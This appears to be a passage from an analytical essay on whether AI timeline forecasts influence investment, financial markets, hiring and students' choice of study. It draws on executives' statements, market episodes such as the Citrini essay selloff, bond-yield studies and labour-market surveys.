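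Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so the company would have to commit to the spending long before it had the income. Amodei said that if it bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and its revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Growth of fivefold instead of tenfold, or a delay of a year, would also bankrupt it.

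He was fairly confident about the technology but less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought that could take one year, two years or, less likely, five. An AI company therefore needs to forecast both when the technology will arrive and when customers will pay for it, but most published forecasts cover only the technology.

Patel objected that buying more would be worthwhile if a competitor was doing so. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Patel also suggested that Anthropic's caution would suit someone who thought the big revenues were ten years away. Amodei disagreed, saying he expected the industry's revenue to reach trillions before 2030. He estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this figure would roughly triple each year. At that rate the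 industry would be spending trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029, even though no single company could safely commit to that much in advance. If he is right, a company's orders are a poor guide to its timeline, because it may be buying less only because it fears its forecast is off by a year.

Suppose, in the two-firm example, that a late market bankrupts a firm that built now, so that it loses its 100 and its share of the prize, while a richer rival survives. The threshold rises from 79% to 91% for a prize of 240, and from 43% to 73% for a prize of 400. No prize, however large, brings it below 50%, because a firm that builds too early loses its share, just as one that builds too late does. Given the same short timeline, a company with large profits from other products might therefore build, while a start-up that depends on its investors might hold back. This assumes that both have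 done the calculation. Amodei had the impression that some of Anthropic's competitors had not, and were making huge commitments because they sounded cool.

### Households competing for the same prize

Expectations of AGI could also affect how much everyone else saves, and so how much money is available to invest. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over all human work. The total amount of labour stays the same, but once AI arrives, each household controls a share of it proportional to its wealth. Productivity growth then jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. All households start with the same wealth and hold the same beliefs about the arrival date, which Maresca takes either from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra or from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

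When wealth determines who controls AI labour, households compete for it by saving, at first about 80% of everything the economy produces. Because they all do this, nobody's share increases and everyone is worse off than if they had agreed to save less, much as when two firms both build early. Without this competition, households in most versions of the model would save less than usual because they expect to be rich later. They would even run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, so a short timeline would leave less money for investment.

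Interest rates also rise, because a household that lends out its money gives up capital that would have won it more AI labour, and it wants to be compensated. In the model, competition raises the one-year interest rate from about 3% to 9.85% using Cotra's dates and to 16.34% using those from Metaculus. The Metaculus forecast puts more probability on the next few years, so the difference between the two rates gives some idea of how much a shorter timeline raises interest rates in the model.

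The size of these effects is hard to believe. Maresca calls the savings rates extreme and points out that ordinary households probably do not share the beliefs of AI forecasters. The model also takes the arrival date as given, so it leaves out the last step of the feedback loop, in which extra capital brings AI forward. It is more useful for showing that the direction of the effect depends on what people think AI will do to them. Those who expect to share in the gains may spend more today, while those who expect to have to compete for them may save. The interest rates matter for companies too. If belief in short timelines became widespread, it might make loans much more expensive for a company borrowing to build data centres.

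### Suppliers need to agree on a date

To build a large data centre, an AI company needs chips, electricity and usually loans from other companies, and each supplier may lose money if the others are not ready. For example, a power station may be built for data centres that never get their chips, or a chip factory's customers may be unable to get electricity. One supplier's decision to build therefore encourages the others, which makes them trackers in Palacio-Vera's sense. They may all build for 2030 or all wait for 2045, depending on which AI timeline they expect.

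A published timeline could help AI companies and their suppliers settle on a date, but only if they believe it. In April 2025, Leicht argued in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that the people who license power supply and expand chip production were too sceptical about future demand for AI. He also argued that decisions already made would largely determine how much computing power was available in 2027. If so, a short timeline that convinces only the AI companies may have little effect on what they can build, and one that convinces suppliers only a year before the predicted date would come too late to add much computing power by then.

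### Did Moore's law drive the chip industry?

Chip companies have coordinated around a forecast for decades, so their history is the best available test of how a forecast affects the development it predicts. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Fairchild Semiconductor and later Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

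Belief in Moore's law probably had little to do with its early success. Moore told Mollick (2006) of the 1975 version, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." Its influence grew later, and van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, quotes Moore as saying that it came to almost drive the industry.

Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes a more deliberate process, in which Moore used the law to push innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed new materials and manufacturing equipment in time. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and established national, and later international, technology roadmaps. The roadmaps set dated targets for future generations of chips, including some that nobody yet knew how to meet, so the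 makers of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, could work to the same schedule as chemical suppliers. Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* likewise describes chipmaking innovation as synchronised across many fields of engineering.

There is some evidence that firms tried to beat the schedule. Flamm reports that a new generation of manufacturing technology appeared roughly every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, then about every two years during the period of the roadmaps. We would expect this change if each firm assumed its rivals would meet the published date, although fiercer competition could have had the same result without any roadmap.

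Trying to get ahead could backfire, as it did for American firms developing the 64K memory chip around 1980. They used experimental techniques that they hoped would also prepare them for the next generation of chips. Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick concludes that firms lost out to competitors when they went faster than the curve as well as when they fell behind it.

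Mollick's account also gives the best reasons to think the forecast had less effect than people suppose. Demand for memory chips was almost unlimited, and costs fell quickly as production rose, so firms that arrived late had to sell at low prices before they had brought their own costs down. Before Japanese firms entered the market, a delay at a few American companies could hold up a whole generation of chips. After that, American companies that delayed would lose customers to foreign rivals. Engineers also kept improving the standard method of lithography, which some firms had expected to stop working by the mid-1980s.

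Moore's law also looks more accurate in hindsight than it was. Moore and others changed its rate and the type of chip it covered, and his graph left out the years from 1965 to 1968, when no product came close to the trend. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* rejects the idea that progress was inevitable, but credits engineering and market incentives as well as expectations.

Demand, competition and physics probably explain why chips kept improving, while the roadmaps helped suppliers be ready at the same time. Nobody can measure how much time this saved, because there was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare with. If AI is similar, a widely shared AGI date would mainly prevent delays caused by suppliers not being ready at the same time. But "AGI by 2030" is much less useful to a supplier than a roadmap, because a power company can't work out from it how many gigawatts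 to provide or where. Amodei's estimate that annual additions to computing capacity will triple each year is closer to what suppliers need, even though it isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### How long will investors pay for a prediction?

Leicht doubts that forecasts alone can sustain investment in AI. He describes this investment as a gamble on predictions, and argues that investors will demand more proof as the sums grow. He expected AI developers to soon ask for amounts equal to sizeable parts of major countries' GDP, and thought that only widespread use of AI in the real economy could justify them. But widespread use takes computing power away from research and provokes public opposition. Both would slow development, so a short timeline becomes harder to meet the more money it requires.

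Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that these effects were real, but thought AI companies could do without public proof at the critical time. They expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, to take only about a year, and thought private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. They pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $30 billion that had never made a product.

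That valuation is good evidence that some investors will back a prediction without any revenue. But it is about a thirtieth of the $1 trillion a year that Amodei was discussing, and a company's valuation is not the amount investors have handed over. If data centres take one or two years to build, AI companies must commit most of the money for a one-year intelligence explosion before it begins. This makes the reply more convincing for the year itself, since most of the computing power would already exist. It does not answer Leicht's objection for the years before, when investors would have to pay for construction without having seen the most impressive demonstrations.

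## Have AI forecasts moved money in practice?

Share prices respond much faster than construction plans, so a forecast should affect them first. The clearest episode began on Sunday 22 February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* online. The essay, better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo looking back from 30 June 2028. In its scenario, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak.

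In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers spend less, so other companies cut staff too. Shoppers' AI agents also undercut businesses that depend on habit. The agents compare dozens of delivery services instead of opening DoorDash, and pay in digital currencies to avoid the card fees that Mastercard and American Express rely on.

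The essay's preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and the essay gives no probabilities and no date for AGI. But it does give near dates for AI's effects on the economy, as *AI 2027* did for AI research, and a nervous investor could easily read it as a short timeline.

### The day after the essay

On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 821 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell 1%. Companies mentioned in the essay fell much more. KQ2, a local broadcaster, reported falls of 7.2% for American Express, 6.6% for DoorDash and 8.9% for the private equity firm KKR.

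The essay's effect is harder to measure because President Trump had announced on the Saturday that new temporary tariffs would be 15% instead of 10%. The Associated Press report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), led with the tariffs. It also described investors selling shares in companies that AI might displace, but did not mention Citrini.

The timing is slight evidence that the essay contributed to the fall. Sosnick (2026), writing for the broker Interactive Brokers at midday, noted that the S&P 500 had opened roughly flat and even risen briefly before fears about AI took hold, and that people were blaming the essay. Traders had known about the tariffs for two days by then, so tariffs are less likely to explain the whole fall. But traders could also have read the essay before the market opened.

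Comparing companies is more informative. A payment company's shares fell seven times as much as the average large firm's, and tariffs do not obviously explain the difference. The market report *Stock Market Update* linked the falls in payment shares to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners, one of the essay's main arguments. KKR is a weaker example because private equity firms were already under pressure after the asset manager Blue Owl restricted withdrawals the week before. The essay probably did move some of these shares, but its effect on the whole market is much harder to establish.

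The S&P 500 had regained all its losses for the week by Wednesday's close, as Choe (2026) reported in *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday’s spooked stock swoon*. But American Express and Mastercard, both of which appear in the essay, fell again on Tuesday while the index was rising, according to The Edge Singapore.

In a rebuttal published that week, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, and that the share of people using AI at work every day was stable. It argued that new technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, even if they keep improving. It added that replacing office workers would need vastly more computing power, and that companies would stop replacing people if demand pushed the price of computing above the price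 of human labour. The rebuttal is mostly about how fast businesses will adopt AI, and it leaves open how soon AI will become more capable.

### Why would an essay with no news in it move prices?

Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who were already anxious about the economy and the threat of war. Citrini's essay contained no new facts, but investors in February 2026 were worried about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. According to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*, Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, similarly said that the essay had been a focus for investors who already had these concerns, and that he would not have made it free if he had expected it to move shares.

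A focal point can affect a market even if it gives investors no new information. A shareholder who doubts the scenario may still sell because they expect others to, like a depositor joining a bank run. But the same shareholder might have sold a week later for another reason. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes whole sectors falling that month after minor product launches, including a logistics tool from a tiny company that used to sell karaoke machines. In such a market, the essay may have influenced the timing of the selling more than whether it happened.

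It is also unclear whether any of this affected AI development. When someone sells a DoorDash share, another investor buys it, and no AI laboratory gains or loses any money. The essay did influence professional forecasting at Aberdeen Investments, an asset manager, where it inspired a new scenario called "AI eats all the jobs". That is good evidence that the essay influenced what some investors thought about, but very weak evidence that it changed when anything happened.

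### News about what AI can already do

For comparison, IBM's shares fell 13% on 23 February, in the same week, after Anthropic had publicised an existing AI capability, Claude's ability to modernise COBOL code. Many banks still run on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and firms such as IBM earn money by maintaining these old systems.

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) measured the reaction across 31 companies. Eight sold services for old computer systems, sixteen were financial firms likely to use such systems, and seven were large software and infrastructure companies that served as the benchmark. Gong estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the benchmark, then subtracted the predicted return from the actual one. The table gives the average difference around 24 February, which Gong treats as the date the market absorbed the news. The last column is the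 first column of results minus the second.

| Group | 23–25 February | 24–25 February | 23 February (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service vendors | −6.39% | −0.92% | −5.47% |
| Financial firms | −2.61% | +0.26% | −2.87% |

Most of the vendors' 6.4% loss came on 23 February, the day of the Citrini selloff, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that investors respond to demonstrated abilities. The financial group includes American Express and Capital One, which both appear in the Citrini essay. Their falls of 7.2% and 8.8% that day account for about one percentage point of the group's average loss, before any adjustment for the benchmark. The study therefore cannot cleanly separate investors' response to news about what AI can do from their response to a story about what it might do.

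Gong's result for an earlier Anthropic announcement avoids this problem because that announcement came on 27 January, nearly four weeks before the essay appeared. The vendors lost 2.2% relative to the benchmark over three days. Gong calls the study exploratory, with a small sample and a simplified benchmark. Shares of companies in the same business also tend to rise and fall together, so these eight provide less evidence than eight independent cases would.

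Larger samples give similar results. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of leading models and found that the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed in the days around each release. But investors do not always react at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after data on the model's use and outside analyses had circulated. When another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026, the reaction was almost immediate. Both periods contained other important news, so the size of the reactions is uncertain. Still, the delay in 2025 suggests that investors needed help interpreting the model, and published forecasts are one source of such help.

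Frightening coverage of AI does not generally seem to have had a lasting effect on share returns. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of risk they described. Shares sensitive to news about job losses and other social and environmental harms did not reliably earn a different return from other shares. The study tests long-run returns, so it could miss a two-day fall, and its data end before the Citrini essay.

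### What do bond markets expect?

Bonds may be a better guide than shares to what investors believe about AGI, because a company's shares can fall if AI succeeds without it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expect either enormous wealth or human extinction have little reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract savings, so long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise.

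In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect in their own consumption. If impatience is 1%, the rate is 3% when people expect 2% growth and 11% when they expect 10%. Actual long-term rates have been far lower than 11%, which suggests that most investors do not expect AI to transform the economy soon. Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher growth expectations tend to have higher long-term real rates, so the theory has some support outside AI.

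Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term US bond yields fell around the releases of leading AI models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) describes the puzzling size of the effect. Together, the releases of 2023 and 2024 left yields about 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, when the average yield was around 4.25%. If the theory is right, investors responded to better AI by expecting less growth, or by deciding that utopia and extinction were both less likely. Yet forecasters were moving their AGI dates earlier over the same period.

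The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Chow and colleagues describe how high rates would be if investors expected transformative AI, while Andrews and Farboodi measured how rates changed when a model came out. Rates can be low because few investors expect AGI and still fall a little further at each release. The direction is harder to reconcile, but an investor might reasonably think that better AI will cost people their jobs, and that they will save more in case it does. The Citrini essay imagines just this, with the yield on ten-year government bonds falling from 4.3% to 3.2% as office workers cut their spending. (The real yield fell from 4.08% to 4.03% on the Monday after publication, though investors also buy bonds when tariffs worry them.)

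The effect of model releases on yields may also be smaller than it first appeared. Almost all the models Andrews and Farboodi studied were closed, meaning users cannot download them. Björkegren added open models, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. With both kinds pooled, the effect was roughly zero. Investors have little apparent reason to draw opposite conclusions about growth from such similar technology, so the release dates may have coincided with other events that moved yields.

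Björkegren also checked whether bond yields moved differently when Metaculus forecasters had brought their AGI date forward around a release, and found no meaningful difference. The sample is small and the forecasts may have followed the releases, but the result gives no sign that bond investors were paying attention to published timelines.

### How much are companies spending, and why?

Companies are spending far more on data centres than any amount the Citrini essay moved. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The Citrini essay had imagined the largest data-centre companies spending $150–200 billion a quarter in 2027, so it was too cautious on this point. By the end of October the four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026,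 but had given only qualitative guidance for 2027.

| Company | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October | Main public reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | Customers already want the capacity |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | Underinvesting is the greater risk |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion | Customers already want the capacity |
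| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | Superintelligence might come early |

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He reasoned that Alphabet could put spare data centres to other uses, so building too many would not be a disaster. This is the pre-emption argument, but Pichai gave no date for AGI.

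Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has come much closer to citing a timeline. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk, because a company that planned for superintelligence in five years would be out of position if it were possible in three. On an earnings call the next month, he said that people's predictions ranged from a few years to seven or more, and that Meta should build early to be ready for the most optimistic of them. If superintelligence took longer, he said, Meta could use the computing power in its existing business, and at worst it would stop building for a while.

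This is the best public evidence that AI timelines have factored into a decision about capital spending. Meta could survive building too early because of its advertising profits, while Anthropic might not, so even a modest chance of early superintelligence could justify Meta's spending. However, executives on earnings calls are defending their spending to shareholders, and Zuckerberg may have wanted the data centres for other reasons and used the timelines to justify them. He also did not say that any particular published forecast had changed Meta's plans.

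Amazon and Microsoft have mostly talked about present demand. Andy Jassy of Amazon said in February 2026 that the company was earning money from new AI capacity as fast as it could install it. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October 2025 that the company expected to remain short of capacity until at least mid-2026. A year later, Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion because other companies had delivered capacity late, which suggests that suppliers were limiting its spending more than doubts about AI were.

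### A fund built on a timeline

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offers the most direct case of a forecast attracting money. In June 2024 he published "Situational Awareness", a long essay arguing from trends in computing power and algorithms that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. It also predicted that companies would be building trillion-dollar clusters of chips by the end of the decade. He then founded an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, to bet on these predictions. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and by August 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion.

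The first three steps of the feedback loop are unusually easy to see in this case because investors gave money to the person who wrote the forecast. Some of them knew the AI industry well and may already have held similar views, but they probably would not have given so much to a first-time fund manager in their twenties without the essay.

The last step is much weaker, because a fund that buys existing shares pays the previous owner rather than the company. The company gains only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise new money. Even if the whole $1.5 billion had gone into data centres, it would have been about 0.2% of what the four largest spenders planned for 2026. The essay may have had more influence through executives and officials who read it, but we can't infer that from the size of the fund.

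### Is the money following sales instead?

A simpler explanation for most of the spending is that customers are paying for AI. The writer Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are also growing quickly. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter ending in September, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). These figures would give a company good reason to build more data centres even if its directors had never read an AGI forecast.

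Current sales do not cover all of this spending, though. The two laboratories' $100 billion is about a seventh of what the four big companies planned to spend in 2026, and Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that the five largest technology companies now spend more on AI than their operations generate. The comparison with revenue is rough, because a data centre earns money for years and the cloud companies have many other AI customers. Even so, somebody must expect sales to keep rising steeply. That is a forecast, but it isn't the same as an AGI timeline, because a company could justify the same building plan by expecting today's kind of AI to find many more customers.

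To separate the two explanations, we need periods when timelines and sales moved in different directions. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's timelines lengthened by a few years while sales rose. If outside timelines had been driving spending, this lengthening should have discouraged it. Instead, the four companies began 2026 planning to spend at least $640 billion, compared with about $250 billion in 2024. This favours the simpler explanation, but it doesn't rule out an effect from executives' own timelines, which may not have lengthened.

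Shareholders' behaviour is also easier to explain by sales than by AI forecasts. In October 2026, Alphabet kept its spending plans unchanged but reported slower growth in advertising revenue. Its market value then fell by almost $500 billion. Investors who expected AGI in two or three years would presumably care less about one quarter's advertising revenue, unless they thought AI was already taking Google's customers.

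Companies with little or no AI revenue provide the best evidence that forecasts have moved money. Sales cannot explain the valuation of Safe Superintelligence, for example. Meta is a less extreme case because AI helps it sell advertising, but it has no cloud business on the scale of its three rivals' and so has fewer outside customers waiting for capacity. Its chief executive also talks the most openly about when superintelligence will arrive. If timelines affect capital spending at any of the largest companies, they most likely do so at Meta, which accounts for about a fifth of the total.

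Companies' internal records would reveal more than their public statements about whether AI forecasts drive their spending. A company responding to customer demand should build when it has signed contracts and use most of its new chips to answer customers' requests. A company acting on a short timeline should reserve power before it has customers, devote more of its chips to training new models, and keep building when sales disappoint. The companies know which they are doing, but they don't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell.

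## Do AI forecasts change who is hired and what people train for?

Forecasts can affect careers and hiring as well as investment, but only some of these changes affect when AGI arrives. An experienced AI researcher who changes jobs may speed up a project within months, while a student who avoids computer science affects progress only years later. A company that stops recruiting junior accountants because it expects AI to do their work has almost no effect on when AGI arrives, and mainly changes who is made worse off by AI.

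### Researchers are worth more when time is short

Training an AI researcher takes about five years, including a doctorate. Suppose a company expects AGI in six years and thinks human research will be worth little after that. A trained researcher it hires today can contribute six years of work, but someone who starts a doctorate today can contribute only one. If the company expects AGI in thirty years, the figures are thirty and twenty-five. Shortening the timeline from thirty years to six therefore raises the value of a trained researcher from 1.2 times that of a new student to six times. If the timeline is five years or less, a new student would finish too late to contribute, so the company can only compete for researchers who are already trained.

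Meta recruited staff for a new superintelligence laboratory in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people could get packages of that size, and that these were not simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who had moved from OpenAI to Meta with colleagues, said that none of them had received such a bonus.

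Newspapers reported that Meta had offered even larger sums. The New York Times described a package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years or more. Meta called that report "inaccurate and ridiculous". Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in July 2025 that pay would be the second-largest driver of cost growth in 2026, partly because the company was adding technical staff.

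Zuckerberg wrote that month that superintelligence was "now in sight", so a short timeline may well have influenced the offers. But Meta also had a more ordinary motive, because its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April. Researchers also become more valuable as a company buys more chips. If one person's idea makes $70 billion of equipment 1% more productive, it is worth $700 million, however far away AGI is. High pay is therefore weak evidence that a company believes in a short timeline.

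The bidding was uneven after that summer. Meta paused hiring in its AI division in August 2025 and cut about 600 AI jobs in October, but spared the new laboratory. Tulloch joined Meta that same month. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Two more co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

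These moves shifted researchers between companies without adding any to the industry. When Meta hires from OpenAI, it gains roughly what OpenAI loses, and both companies lose some time. Higher pay makes AGI arrive sooner only if it attracts people from other fields, such as physics or finance, or moves researchers to places where they have more computing power.

### People who moved into AI safety

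The best evidence that a timeline changed people's careers comes from AI safety, the effort to prevent AI from causing serious harm. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. Its stated reasons included the plausibility of AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. However, the group had ranked AI as its most pressing problem since 2016, so the shorter timeline strengthened an existing priority.

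Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Some of them surely joined because they expected AGI soon, but ChatGPT's release and new funding would probably have attracted many of them anyway.

It is unclear whether these people delay AGI or bring it forward. Some work on regulation, which could delay it. Others make AI systems more reliable, which also makes them easier to sell. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers. OpenAI used this method to make ChatGPT a practical product.

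### Do employers cut jobs before AI can do them?

In January 2026 the management researchers Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan argued in the Harvard Business Review that companies were laying people off because of what AI might do, before AI had shown it could do it. They had surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), a press release for the full report, states that only 2% of organisations had made large cuts "tied to real AI implementation", but nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring "in anticipation of future AI productivity gains".

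The "thirty times" in the title is misleading. According to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, it comes from comparing that 2% with the 60% of organisations that had cut staff in anticipation of AI. But the 60% appears to include smaller cuts, while the 2% covers only large ones. The report also concludes that companies should do more training, which the institute's partner, Scaled Agile, sells.

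Other surveys find far smaller effects. AI News (2026) describes a study of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Over 90% of firms reported that AI had not measurably changed their headcount over the previous three years. Differences in question wording are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they may explain part of it, since an executive who leaves a post empty in case AI can soon fill it might not count that as an effect of AI.

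The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked local firms about AI every August since 2024. The bank's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 4% of service firms that used AI had laid off workers because of it in the past six months, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people than they would have without AI, while 13% had hired more.

These firms tend to expect more layoffs than they make. Fortune (2025) reported that 13% of AI-using service firms expected layoffs in the months after the 2025 survey. The New York Fed (2025) noted that about the same share had expected layoffs the year before, but very few had made any. The 4% in 2026 is not an exact test of the 2025 expectation, because the two surveys covered different six-month periods. But McKinsey (2026) also found that reductions over the past year fell well short of what its survey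 respondents had predicted.

Forecasts probably affect hiring before they affect layoffs. Hiring someone is partly irreversible, like building the widget factory in Pindyck's example, because the company pays for recruitment and training and may later have to pay for dismissal. A manager who suspects that AI will do a job in two years can leave the post empty and wait. If the manager is wrong, the company can usually hire someone later, but a young person looking for a first job may have lost a year or two of experience.

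### An experiment on employers' beliefs

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested whether changing employers' beliefs changes their hiring. They surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025, with a final sample of 1,736 responses. The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations a computer could do. A randomly chosen three-quarters of them then saw expert estimates for some or all of the occupations. The expert estimates, which included 100% for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisers, were much higher than most advisers had guessed.

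Those who saw all four estimates raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. They also expected more revenue and profit, and employers who saw expert estimates were more likely to plan staff training and to be open to adopting AI. But they did not change their hiring plans, and the researchers found no change in the vacancies these employers advertised.

This is the strongest evidence on the question because participants were chosen at random to see the estimates, but it may not apply to other employers. German tax firms have struggled for years to find junior staff, and they charge largely fixed fees, so a firm that saves time has a good reason to take on more clients instead of cutting jobs. The experts were also estimating what computers could already do. A forecast that AI would replace tax clerks by a particular date might have had a different effect.

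### What has happened to young workers?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, or how many of their tasks language models could do or help with. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

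Companies mostly created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. We would expect this whether companies were anticipating AI or AI had already taken over some junior tasks. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which seems to favour the second explanation, but a manager worried about the future would probably stop hiring for the same jobs.

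The gap may also have causes unrelated to AI. Trends in exposed and less exposed jobs differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

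Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

None of these studies can separate the effect of expecting AI from the effect of using it, because they record how many people companies employ but not why. To do that, researchers would need to link payroll records to the dates when each company began using AI for particular tasks, and to surveys of what its managers expected beforehand. A company is probably acting on a forecast if it stops hiring before it uses AI and its remaining staff produce no more than before. Automation is the better explanation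 if hiring falls only after AI has taken over the work.

In research by the outplacement firm Careerminds, cited by HCAMag, 35.6% of employers that had cut jobs because of AI had already rehired for more than half of the roles. Some of them said their AI tools had needed more human help than expected, which suggests they had acted on a forecast that proved too optimistic.

Most of these cuts have little effect on when AGI arrives, unless the savings pay for AI. TechTarget (2026) reports that technology companies had announced more than 127,000 layoffs in 2026, with more than 97,000 attributed to AI. That total includes layoffs made to free up money for AI investment, which help fund faster development. However, TechTarget doubts that AI is the real reason for many of the layoffs.

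### Why are fewer students choosing computer science?

The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that in autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year US colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total enrolment barely changed, and the number of undergraduates studying health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%.

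In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, an October 2025 survey of 3,801 students, 16% said they had already changed their major because of AI's potential impact. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) adds that 70% of technology students had thought at least a fair amount about changing, compared with 54% of business students. The respondents came from a volunteer panel, so they may not be typical. The published results also do not show which majors students switched to, and some may have switched to AI.

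Students also had reasons to worry that didn't depend on forecasts. Job advertisements for software developers had already fallen, and a student who sees recent graduates struggling to find work may choose another subject without any view about AGI. The economist Richard Freeman described a similar response to the job market among engineers in the 1970s. High salaries attracted students, who graduated together several years later and pushed salaries down, which deterred the next group. Enrolment in computer science also fell for several years after the dot-com crash of 2000, when few people expected AI to replace programmers.

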